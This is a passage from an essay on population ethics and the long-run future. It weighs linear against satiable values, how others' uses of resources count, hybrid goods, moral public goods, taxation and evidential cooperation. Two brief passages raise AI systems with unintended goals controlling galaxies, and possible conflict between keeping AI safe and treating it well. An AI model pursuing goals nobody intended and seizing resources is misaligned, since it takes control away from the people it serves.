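Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background population is at least much larger than the present human population, since it includes past animals. At any recent time, the Earth has had trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. But a population of that size wouldn't be enough to make average utilitarianism linear over the whole future. They cite an estimate by Bostrom that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² century-long human lives, which is vastly more than the number of insects.

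The case for linearity over that range therefore depends on what exists elsewhere. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that on leading theories the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may be infinite. They think it very likely that vast numbers of alien civilisations exist beyond our reach. If so, even a view that puts an upper limit on the value of the whole universe is linear in practice, because humanity's contribution covers only a tiny stretch of a smooth curve, and such a stretch is almost straight.

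### Putting the limit on humanity's contribution

The correct values can remain satiable despite all those aliens if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes to the universe. This fits many people's intuitions. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) imagine a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on or near the Earth. Their intuitions strongly favor this future over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, because the views that support it have serious problems.

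One problem is that someone who applies the satiable formula to humanity's contribution alone can prefer the worse of two gambles. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the rest of the universe contains 0 or 10 units of value. Option A adds 10 units either way. Option B adds 21 units if the rest of the universe is empty and 1 if it isn't. The universe ends up with 10 or 20 units under A and 11 or 21 under B, at even odds in both cases, so B is plainly better for the universe. But with *k* = 10, the formula applied to humanity's contribution alone gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of about 0.38.

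Such a person violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that people who want to make a difference and are averse to risk can also violate this principle, and that a group of such people can bring about a worse result when each acts on those preferences.

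The limit must also be low. If it is far above anything humanity could achieve with the resources within reach, the view is in practice linear, because value keeps rising at a nearly constant rate as resources increase.

The limit on value can apply to goods minus bads, or to goods and bads separately. Suppose that millions of galaxies of goods exactly cancel out a million galaxies of bads, so that the future is no better than extinction. If the limit applies to the difference, adding one happy society around a single star could make the future mostly great, which seems absurd. Counting goods and bads separately avoids this, but then even tiny amounts of bad can prevent a mostly-great future.

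The commenter OscarD suggested another way to avoid the absurd result, which is to multiply average welfare by a function of population size that gradually levels off. One more happy society would then make almost no difference. MacAskill agreed that this works, but said the view must still be about humanity's contribution to avoid being linear in practice. He added that the view would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

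That last problem affects many views with an upper limit on value. If there is no similar limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction may look like the safer choice. But if there is a lower limit, further suffering makes almost no difference to the value of a world already close to it, so it could be right to risk an astronomical amount of suffering there for a small chance of some happiness.

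Linear views also have counterintuitive implications. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of a hundred billion happy people around the Sun. Someone who finds this harder to believe than anything above has reason to think the correct values are satiable, in which case a secure 1% share could be enough without any trade. For everyone else, the outcome depends much more on what other people want.

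## What other groups' uses of resources are worth by the correct values

When a minority with correct values holds 1% of all resources, the total value achieved also depends on how other people use the remaining 99%. Their projects could be close to ideal, worthless or terrible by the correct values. The four combinations of linear and satiable preferences left this out because each group in them saw no value in the other's favorite use of resources.

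Suppose the correct values are linear. Let *s* be the share of resources that people use as the correct values direct, and let *q* be the average worth of a unit of everything else, where the best possible use of a unit is worth 1. The value of the future, as a fraction of achievable value, is

*V* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

When *q* is 1, other people's uses of resources are as good as the minority's own. When *q* is 0, their uses are neutral, equivalent to leaving the resources untouched. When *q* is negative, their uses do harm, and *q* can fall below −1 if the most harm a unit of resources can do exceeds the most good it can do.

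| Average worth of other uses, *q* | Value if *s* is 1% | Value if *s* is 10% | *s* needed for half of achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 55.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 19.0% | 44.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 10.1% | 49.9% |
| −0.1 | −8.9% | 1.0% | 54.5% |

With *q* at 0.5, the future is mostly great even if the minority directs only 1% of the resources, and raising its share to 10% would add less than five percentage points of achievable value. With *q* at −0.1 and the same 1% share, the world is worse than an empty one, and the minority would need 9.1% of the resources to bring the total value up to zero. So for a small minority, *q* often matters more than *s*. Starting from a 1% share and a *q* of zero, raising *q* to 0.1 adds as much value as raising the share to 10.9%.

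Because *q* is an average, a few people can have a large effect on it. If 98 of the other 99 units are worth 0.1 each and the last one is worth −10, the average is slightly below zero.

### Why other people's uses might be good

People with almost any values have some use for happiness and knowledge. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which nobody aims at the good for its own sake. People there would still acquire knowledge, spread life, build complex things and satisfy at least some preferences, because these are useful for nearly any plan. If any of them is good in itself, that raises *q* even though nobody is trying to raise it. But people make less of something when they want it only as a means than when they want it for its own sake. For example, someone who buys books to read will end up with fewer than a collector who wants as many as possible.

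Self-interest could raise *q* more, since most people want to be happy. But it would bring *q* close to 1 only if what is best for each person were also best overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one set of views on which this might be true, where only wellbeing matters and anyone who has a truly valuable experience tends to recognise its value. Self-interested people would then seek out the same excellent experiences. Even then, the best experiences might be possible only for minds so alien that nobody alive today could become one and remain the same person. Self-interested people would also have little reason to create additional happy people.

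Another worry is that people who want happiness will lose the competition for space to people who only want to expand. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, imagines two civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would get almost as much space as the Locusts, because they can expand in the same way until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives.

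Their self-replicating probes would have to carry instructions to do this, but these might add only a billionth to the enormous amount of data a probe needs for navigation and manufacturing. Shulman suggests this could slow travel by as little as a trillionth. While the Locusts covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the effect of random differences in the distances between stars. A slower group would still lose an endless race, but this race ends because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach.

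The argument makes a good case that creating happiness would take few resources, but it leaves open whether anyone would use resources that way. A commenter on the post doubted that people would build instructions for creating happiness into their probes when they got nothing out of it. Shulman replied that launching the probes would take a huge effort, and that people would be unlikely to rally around replicators with no further purpose. That seems right, but people could also rally around projects that have little to do with anyone else's happiness.

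Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, is more hopeful about what people will want. He expects people who care about the distant future to gain influence over time, because they save more and plan further ahead, and he thinks most people's wishes for the distant future resemble the moral views they profess. If humanity's long-term values bargained successfully, he expects the result would be perhaps 10 times worse than what his own values could achieve, and probably not 1,000 times worse. If his values were the correct ones, *V* would be around 0.1, and probably above 0.001. Christiano admits that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

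Christiano expects much less from people who don't care about the good at all. He thinks altruists would be responsible for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. In the model, this is true only if the other 99% is worth less than about 0.01 per unit. His main reason is that selfish people have no motive to create large happy populations. Their resources might go to machines that feel nothing, or to minds that crave survival but get no joy from it. So his optimism about the bargain depends on most bargainers having moral aims of some kind.

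AI systems with goals that nobody intended could also direct part of the other 99%. Such a system might have good experiences, but *q* would depend far more on what it did with the galaxies. If it filled them with unconscious factories, it would add very little value, even if it was content itself.

### Why they might be worth almost nothing

On a linear view, some arrangement of matter and energy must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this arrangement could be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They think the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value by comparison. A group pursuing other goals would come close to the best use only by luck.

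MacAskill and Moorhouse draw their evidence partly from human experience. In a survey they cite, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that he was exaggerating. A twofold difference between someone's two most intense experiences is also much smaller than a thousandfold difference between typical and ideal uses of a galaxy. Their stronger argument is that human brains are all very similar, so if experiences vary this much among them, the range across all possible minds could be enormous.

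They also offer a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1, so a single failure can ruin an otherwise excellent future. In their example, the six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021. With five factors drawn at random, the expected product is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If that future counts as the best feasible one, a typical group that never aimed at the good would achieve about 6.5% of what was possible.

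In the same model, a minority could raise *q* by persuading the others to fix a factor they have wrong. Fixing the one bad factor in the six-factor example would raise the product from 0.021 to 0.71, and the future would be mostly great almost regardless of the minority's own share. But this works only if everything else is already going well. In the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary, Shulman pointed out that if value depends on very many fragile factors, people who correct some of them will still have others wrong, so the future will remain far from the best. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with 100 factors, but perhaps not with five.

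Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for the view that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific very high value. The specificity of the best use of resources seems to support this view, since each unit either goes to something very close to the ideal or achieves almost nothing. But people can divide resources between uses, so the total value can still fall in between. If *q* is zero, *V* equals *s*, and a universe in which the right people direct 30% of the resources has 30% of achievable value.

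### Uses that do harm

The toy model can't give a result below zero, because none of its factors can be negative. In practice, people use some resources in ways that are worse than leaving them unused. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think their suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, but their suffering is a side effect of producing the cheap meat people want.

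Something similar could happen with digital minds, on a much larger scale. If owners could do whatever they liked with them, as people do with software today, they might run vast numbers of digital workers whose lives were bad. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep those systems from threatening humanity without mistreating them. If so, even well-meaning owners might harm their systems while keeping them under control.

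Wild animals are a harder case because people disagree about whether spreading them would be bad. Tomasik's deep ecologists might want living ecosystems on as many planets as possible. His animal welfarists, and others who give special weight to suffering, would see that as spreading hunger, disease and predation across the galaxy. The same planets could have a *q* near 1 by one set of values and well below 0 by another.

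People also want some harms to happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute historical wrongs such as the cruel punishment of criminals and prisoners of war to prevailing moral beliefs, not to a lack of resources. People who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer won't stop believing it when they get richer, and they might be able to make the punishment last much longer.

In another exchange under Shulman's post, he and a commenter discussed how negative *q* could get. The commenter worried about sadism, simulated wildlife and game characters who feel real pain, and said that most people he had discussed this with were indifferent. Shulman expected trends against cruelty to continue, helped by substitutes such as cultured meat and programs that enjoy acting as if they were in pain. He also thought that a passionate minority could outweigh a much larger quantity of unpleasant simulations,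 because the minority would design minds for happiness while nobody would design the simulations to maximize suffering. The commenter conceded that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

In the model, a 1% minority can outweigh everyone else in this way as long as *q* is no lower than about −0.01. That would only bring the future's value up to about zero, which is far from mostly great. It also doesn't help if, as some views hold, one being's happiness can't make up for another's suffering.

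### Hybrid goods

Two groups can sometimes do better by sharing resources than by dividing them. Suppose hedonists care only about bliss, a second group cares mainly about wisdom, and each controls half of the resources. If neither sees any value in what the other makes, each gets half the value it could get from all of the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the two groups might instead create a single society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If this hybrid scores 0.9 by each group's values, both get 90%. A group that started with 1% of the resources would also get 90% if everyone adopted the hybrid, because *q* would be 0.9.

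The gain comes from resources that serve both goods at once. Suppose running any mind takes 8 units of resources, and making it blissful or making it wise takes 1 unit more. A mind with one quality takes 9 units and a mind with both takes 10. The same resources therefore support 90% as many minds with both qualities as with only one, so the hybrid scores 0.9. If running a mind took no resources, one quality would take 1 unit and both would take 2. The hybrid would then score 0.5, no better for these two groups than dividing the resources.

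This helps to explain why two linear views rarely have a good hybrid. A group that wants as much of one thing as possible has reason to remove everything that doesn't contribute to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that lives designed for ever more pleasure might come to resemble an undifferentiated state of bliss, with few preferences and presumably little use for wisdom. The better each group gets at making what it wants, the less the two designs have in common. Groups with satiable preferences can be less exact, because they can make up for an inefficient design by producing more of it. If 0.001% of the resources, put to the best use, is enough for half of what a group wants, then filling the universe with a hybrid only a thousandth as efficient would still give the group 99% of what it wants.

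Similar values don't guarantee a good hybrid either. The two believers with different gods have none, because no act of worship can be devoted exclusively to both gods. A monastery in a protected forest, however, could satisfy the environmentalist and either believer. By one believer's values, the other's temples might even have a negative *q*, because they are monuments to a false god, although an outsider would find it hard to tell the two believers' ideal worlds apart.

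Some pairs of values seem to rule out a hybrid. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* gave the example of one person who sees nature as a hell of suffering and another who would find life in a fully AI-managed environment a kind of torture. The essay's author replied that his claim was about the values people actually hold. That defence is reasonable if such pairs are rare, but some people already care about wild animal suffering, and others want nature left alone. Tomasik's compromise between ecologists and welfarists suggests that even these two groups could do better by compromising than by fighting.

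### When the minority can pay for less harm

The minority may have to give up much less to change how others use their resources than to acquire those resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of digital minds. If most people don't care about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it while giving up little, the few who do care could bargain for a large improvement.

Suppose the majority's digital workers have bad lives, so that *q* is −0.1, and that treating them decently would use 0.1% of the majority's resources. A minority with 1% of all resources could fully compensate the majority with about a tenth of what it owns. If the workers' lives became neutral, the value of the future would rise from −8.9% to 0.9%. If the workers flourished and *q* rose to 0.5, it would reach 50.5%.

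The result is very sensitive to how many resources decent treatment requires. If it used up 2% of the resources involved, the minority could provide it for only about half of the workers, even by giving away everything it had. If those workers' lives became neutral and the rest stayed unchanged, the value of the future would still be about −5%. However, a minority with linear preferences should be willing to give up this much, since it gains roughly whenever the improvement per unit is greater than the resources given up per unit.

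When a harm is a side effect, the minority can probably get others to stop it for little in return. A factory owner loses little by switching to an equally productive design of mind that enjoys the work, and someone who watches simulated battles may not care whether the soldiers are only acting. A person who wants wrongdoers to suffer can't accept a painless substitute, so the minority would have to offer something that person wants even more. If Bradley and Saad are right about the conflict between safety and good treatment, owners could also want a lot in return for some improvements for digital minds, because they would see those improvements as dangerous. If groups learned that they could be compensated for stopping a harm, some might start one for that purpose, which would be a threat.

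### How one part in 10²² could spoil the future

In the model, small amounts of harm do limited damage. If people put 99% of resources to the best use and 1% to something exactly as bad as the best use is good, the future has 98% of the value it would have if all resources went to the best use. Its value drops below zero only if the bad uses are about 100 times as bad as the best use is good, a case MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider.

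MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, however, that putting one part in 10²² of resources to bad uses can be enough to prevent a mostly-great future if value has a low upper limit and goods and bads are counted separately. Intuitively, a hundred billion happy people around a single star would already be a mostly-great future. If so, one star system's worth of goods gets at least halfway to the upper limit, and if bads work symmetrically, one star system's worth of bads gets at least halfway to an equally distant lower limit.

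There are about 10²² stars within reach. Suppose that people fill all of them with good things except one, which they fill with bad. The goods then score almost 1 and the bads score −0.5 or worse, so the total is just under 0.5 at best. In terms of today's global wealth of about $400 trillion, one part in 10²² is about four millionths of a cent. (Forethought's footnote gives less than one ten-millionth of a cent, which is a slip.)

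Under the satiable formula with *k* equal to one star system, just a hundred bad star systems score 100/101, or about 0.99, on the scale of bads, which leaves the future with only 1% of achievable value. If there is no lower limit and each bad star system counts for −0.5, a hundred of them bring the total to about −49. But if the limit applies to goods minus bads, the future still scores almost 1 with a hundred bad systems.

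The share of bad uses the future can tolerate depends on how low the upper limit is. If it took a million star systems to get halfway to the limit, the future could contain a million bad ones, or one part in 10¹⁶, before losing half its value. To tolerate 1% of bad uses, the halfway point would have to be at about 10²⁰ star systems. The happy society around a single star would then be worth almost nothing, so the limit would no longer fit the intuition behind setting it low.

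It is also unclear what should count as a separate bad. OscarD, commenting on MacAskill and finm's summary, asked whether the unit should be a moment, a whole life or a galaxy. Every toothache counts if the unit is a moment, but a happy person's toothache doesn't count if the unit is a whole life, because the life is good overall. Suppose a universe is full of century-long lives, and each includes about a third of a trillionth of a second of suffering, as intense as the rest of the life is good. The suffering would then add up to one part in 10²² of the good. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to count whole lives, or to reject separate counting.

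If the correct values do have this form, the minority's own share of resources hardly matters, since a single star system could provide half of all achievable good. The minority needs everyone else to avoid doing harm, and making deals with most of them isn't enough. A group with a billionth of the resources would control about 10¹³ stars, and if it alone refused every offer and kept even a hundred of them as places of punishment, nearly all the value of the future would be lost.

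## How values that many people share slightly could attract most resources

People who mostly care about their own projects may also care a little about the same moral causes. If so, they might all do better by agreeing to spend most of their resources on those causes. A minority with the correct values and 1% of all resources could then see most of the other 99% put to good use without trading for it.

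The economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that its relief benefited him equally whoever paid. People might therefore be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did", but not otherwise. In a small community, social pressure can assure people that others will contribute, but Friedman thought this was much harder in large, impersonal ones. Although he usually opposed government intervention, he accepted this argument for taxes that guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

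Harold Hochman and James Rodgers formally modeled the idea in 1969. They treated transfers to the poor as a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it. According to Kuehn's *The Hardest of All the Problems* (2022), their colleague James Buchanan at first made an even broader case for redistribution but had largely abandoned it by the mid-1970s.

The term "moral public good" comes from *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) and means something that many people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble gives each peasant's welfare only a millionth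 of the weight he gives his own. To him, a dollar given away is worth a hundredth as much as a dollar kept, so he gives nothing.

A tax on all the nobles is a much better deal for each noble, because for every dollar he pays, the peasants gain a thousand, which he values as much as ten dollars of his own. If the tax didn't change what people earned, every noble would want to raise it until the peasants' total income matched the nobles', which would take about 45% of the nobles' earnings.

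### A million people with a galaxy each

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to space. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use their galaxy for something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or for a shared good that they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone has linear preferences over both and values their private use a thousand times as much as the shared good.

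Suppose a galaxy put to private use is worth 1 to its owner. A galaxy of the shared good is then worth 0.001 to each person. If they act separately, they all choose private use and get 1 each. If they all agree to produce the shared good, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. More generally, if *N* people value private use *r* times as much as the shared good, the agreement multiplies the value each person gets by *N*/*r*. It benefits them whenever *N* is greater than *r*, so here just over a thousand people would be enough.

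If two people with linear preferences have a galaxy each, a hybrid good can at best double the value each of them gets from their galaxy, even if it is almost ideal by both people's values. To gain a hundredfold this way, a hundred people would need a single design that was almost ideal by all hundred value systems, whereas a shared good only has to be worth a little to each of them.

Even after this gain, the participants have only a thousandth of their ideal, which is a million galaxies for private use. But for someone who values only the shared good, the deal turns a worthless future into the best one possible. If the correct values favor that good, the people who hold them get everything they want from a deal that the others make for their own reasons.

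### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's larger model adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people live in a world with $100 trillion, and each person's preferences are

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what the person spends on basic needs such as food and shelter, *y* is what they spend on private uses, and *g* is what everybody together spends on the shared good. A unit of each costs $1. Spending on basic needs has diminishing returns, and the other two terms are linear. People value a dollar of private use 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good.

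People spend each dollar where it adds the most. The next dollar spent on basic needs adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls as *x* rises, while a dollar spent on private uses always adds 0.025. These are equal when √*x* = 20, so people spend $400 on basic needs before spending anything on private uses.

A ruler who owns everything spends $400 on basic needs and the rest of the $100 trillion on private uses. The shared good gets nothing, because a dollar spent on it adds only 5 × 10⁻¹².

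If ten billion people own $10,000 each and don't coordinate, each faces the same comparison as the ruler. Each person spends $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on private uses, so in total $4 trillion goes to basic needs and $96 trillion to private uses.

Now suppose they agree that everyone will contribute equally. For each dollar a person gives up, the shared good gets $10 billion, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person. This is twice the value of a dollar of private use, so people spend nothing on private uses. They now spend on basic needs only until another dollar there is worth 0.05, instead of 0.025. Setting 1/(2√*x*) equal to 0.05 gives √*x* = 10, so each person spends $100 on basic needs and the other $9,900 on the shared good.

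| | Basic needs | Private uses | Shared good | Value to each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Ten billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Coordination moves 99% of the money to the shared good, but each person's value doesn't quite double, because 10 billion people are only twice the 5 billion needed to make the agreement worthwhile. The million galaxy owners, by contrast, were a thousand times the number needed.

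Because the preferences are linear, the change at the threshold is abrupt. If 4.9 billion people with $10,000 each tried to coordinate, they would spend nothing on the shared good under the best agreement, whereas 5.1 billion people would spend about 96% of their money on it. Forethought considers it quite plausible that people will value private uses a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared goods, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion. The argument therefore works only if power is spread across at least thousands of people, and perhaps billions.

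### Free riding

Everyone in the larger model prefers the agreement to no agreement, but each would like even more to be the only person who doesn't contribute. Someone who kept spending on private uses while everybody else contributed would have about 755, compared with 505 for the contributors. The contributors can't exclude that person from the benefits, because anyone who cares whether distant people are happy benefits as soon as those people are happy. By contrast, harbor fees may once have helped to pay for lighthouses, since only ships that used the harbor got the full benefit.

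Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts could solve this, since superintelligent AI should make deals easier to arrange and promises easier to trust. The obvious candidate is an assurance contract, in which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract needs everyone's signature, one person can block it by refusing, even if they are just confused. If it needs only 90%, everyone would prefer to be among the 10% who don't pay.

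Forethought calculates how often a contract of the second kind would succeed. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent privately. If at least 900 of them sign, each signer pays $1, and any money above $900 is wasted. Success is worth $9 to each person, whether or not they signed.

For a given person, signing makes a difference in two cases. If exactly 899 others sign, it brings about the deal and gains that person $8. If 900 or more others sign, it costs $1 for nothing. In equilibrium these balance:

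8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(at least 900 others sign).

This happens when each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. In another equilibrium, nobody signs.

With large populations, the gains have to be enormous. If 100 million people value the shared good at 0.1% of private spending, success is worth $90,000 to each of them for a payment of $1, and the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, success is still worth $900 to each, but the contract almost always fails. Its chance of success works out at about 0.1%. (Forethought gives 0.001%, which looks like a fraction written as a percentage.)

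Other schemes have similar problems. A contract could pay signers a small reward if it fails, but people could still refuse to sign in the hope that it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but somebody has to provide the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that some classes of one-shot voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that everyone contributes to a good of this kind. Schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid, might do better, but Forethought has studied them less.

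Better prediction could make things worse. If the organiser of a contract knew exactly what everyone valued, it could ask only those who would agree. People who foresaw this could change their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared good. The organiser would then leave them out, and others would provide the good that their original values favoured. Since everyone has the same incentive, the deal might collapse. The organiser could commit to including anyone who had ever cared about the good, but this works only if it commits before people change their values.

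### Taxation

Forethought therefore reaches much the same conclusion as Friedman and relies mainly on governments. In the larger model, each person loses 0.025 and gains 0.05 from a $1 tax on everyone, so all ten billion should vote for it.

They would be unanimous only because they all value the shared good. If only 60% did, a majority could still pass the tax, but the other 40% would be paying for something worthless to them, so it would no longer be a trade that each party accepts. That minority could easily be the people with the correct values. Friedman similarly worried that a system in which most people willingly tax themselves to help an unfortunate minority could turn into one where a majority taxes an unwilling minority for its own benefit. He saw no solution except the self-restraint and good will of voters.

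Small taxes may also achieve nothing where people already give voluntarily. In *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, Warr (1982) showed that donors respond to a small tax-funded transfer by cutting their gifts by the same amount, so the total rises only once private giving has fallen to zero. This isn't a problem in Forethought's model, where nobody gives voluntarily.

A more serious limit is that governments can tax only their own citizens. Suppose everyone in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world. Christiano suggests that each country acting alone might spend 10% of its redistribution abroad, though everyone would prefer a treaty that committed them all to 50%. Millions of independent settlements in space would face the same problem, and Forethought sees this as a reason to keep one or a few governments with the power to tax.

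### When a lower price makes no difference

With coordination, a person in the larger model gets $10 billion of the shared good for each dollar they give up. But this low price changes what people do only if they respond to it, and with charity they mostly don't. People who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely start giving a much larger share of their income. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed fraction for good causes. They might behave the same way if a selfish part and a moral part of each mind had bargained over the budget.

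Coordination achieves nothing among people who always give a fixed share to good causes. Someone who always spends 6%, about the share of income that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate billionaires give, will still spend 6% after an agreement. Spreading power more widely won't change the total either, because a single ruler with this habit would also spend 6%.

Diminishing returns have less predictable effects. Suppose each person's value is √*x* + *k*√*g*, where *x* is their private spending and *g* is everyone's spending on the shared good. By Forethought's equations, the ratio of shared to private spending is then *k*²/*N* if *N* people act separately, *k*² if one ruler owns everything, and *k*²*N* if *N* people coordinate. With *k* = 0.1 and a thousand people, the shared good gets 0.001% of all resources in the first case, 1% in the second and 91% in the third. The ruler spends a larger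 share on the shared good than the uncoordinated crowd does because returns on private spending diminish faster when it all goes to one person than when it is spread across a thousand.

A single ruler can even spend more on the shared good than people who coordinate. Suppose 100 people have 1,000 units of resources between them, and each wants only one unit for private use. That unit is worth 1 to its owner, while a unit of the shared good is worth 0.005 to each person. If all 100 gave up their private units, each would lose 1 and gain only 0.5, so they keep those units and leave 900 for the shared good. A single ruler would keep one and leave 999. Forethought found that coordination never reduced spending on the shared good in the cases it examined, but that spreading power more widely sometimes did.

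### The nationalist's better offer

People who value one shared good usually value others too, and they may not gain the most from the one with the widest appeal. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit spent on private use at 1, a unit spent on the nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on the universal good at 0.0001. In the example, the world has ten billion people, and a billion of them are nationalists of the same nation. If those billion each give a unit to the nation, each gains 1,000,000,000 × 0.01, or 10 million. If everyone in the world gives a unit to the universal good, each nationalist gains only 10,000,000,000 × 0.0001, or 1 million.

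Both deals are far better than private use, but the national one is ten times better than the global one. If the world consisted of ten such nations, each would fund its own good and the universal good would get nothing. People would choose the global deal only if they valued the universal good more than a tenth as much as their own nation's.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* finds the same weakness in compromises more generally. Even when a deal benefits everyone, some smaller group may be able to do better by leaving it. In the model, where the parties' contributions add up, there is always a deal that no group would leave if it expected the remaining parties to respond with whichever of their own efficient plans was worst for it. If the remaining parties would instead go back to pursuing their own interests separately, there may be no such deal.

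### What the shared good is worth by the correct values

If enough people can coordinate, which shared goods they value may matter more than how much they value them. In the larger model, 99% of all spending goes to something that people value 5 billion times less than their private uses. If that shared good is also best according to the correct values, and those values are linear, the future has at least 99% of achievable value. If it is only a thousandth as valuable as the best use of resources, the future has about 0.1%, plus the value of the spending on basic needs.

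Coordination can also make the future worse. Forethought mentions that people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave large parts of space as nature preserves, which it counts as having no value. Without such agreements, people might have put the same resources to private uses that were at least slightly good.

Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. This is somewhat reassuring about harmful goods, but much less so about nearly worthless ones. If *No Easy Eutopia* is right that only a narrow range of uses of resources come close to the best, a general wish for happy civilisations isn't specific enough to pick out those uses. Voters might especially value the wellbeing of minds like their own, and so put resources into societies of happy humans even though other minds would get more joy from the same resources.

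The case for optimism is stronger if there are moral facts, because many people might then give at least a little weight to whatever is impartially best, and a little weight is enough for the mechanism to work. A minority with the correct values would then gain more by changing which shared good other people slightly prefer than by making them more generous.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

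Forethought also proposes a way around free riding that needs no government, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) introduced the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can cooperate, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

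Now suppose the letter adds that the organiser chose the players because they think alike. A player can then expect most of the others to reason their way to the same choice she does. Her choice is evidence of what they will choose, even though it doesn't cause it. On this reasoning, she should cooperate if doing so raises her estimate of each other player's chance of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

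Oesterheld combines this with the idea that the universe is probably vast, with many civilisations that can never interact. Some of their members may make decisions in much the same way as people here. In Forethought's version, if someone spends a dollar on her private use, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, but their private uses are worthless to her unless they are exact copies of her. If she spends the dollar on the shared good, that is evidence that they are all funding it, and she values what every one of them produces. The shared good is multiplied, relative to her private use, by roughly

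(correlated agents who share her values about the shared good) / (correlated agents who share her private values),

with each agent weighted by how strongly its decisions correlate with hers.

Forethought suggests that this number could exceed 10³⁰. In the larger model, any number over 5 billion would lead even a lone ruler to fund the shared good. Free riding also loses its advantage, because an agent's decision to free ride is evidence that all the similar agents are free riding too.

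Decision theorists disagree about whether anyone should act on this evidence. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects count, so the player should defect and the galaxy owner should choose private use. Evidential decision theory also takes into account what the action would reveal about other people's choices. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it expected the chooser to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers would take both the box and the prize, and about 20% would take only the box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both, which is the right choice under causal decision theory. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing.

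If someone were going to copy a causal decision theorist tomorrow, she could still have a reason to cooperate with the copies, because a firm commitment today would affect what they did. But she has no such influence over civilisations that already exist elsewhere.

Even for those who accept evidential reasoning, the correlations may be weak. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who tells a player, on good evidence, that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then gives her almost no new evidence about the others, so she has little reason left to cooperate. People on Earth usually know a lot about how others will behave, so he expects the idea to have few implications for how they treat one another. It matters more for dealings with distant civilisations because so little is known about them.

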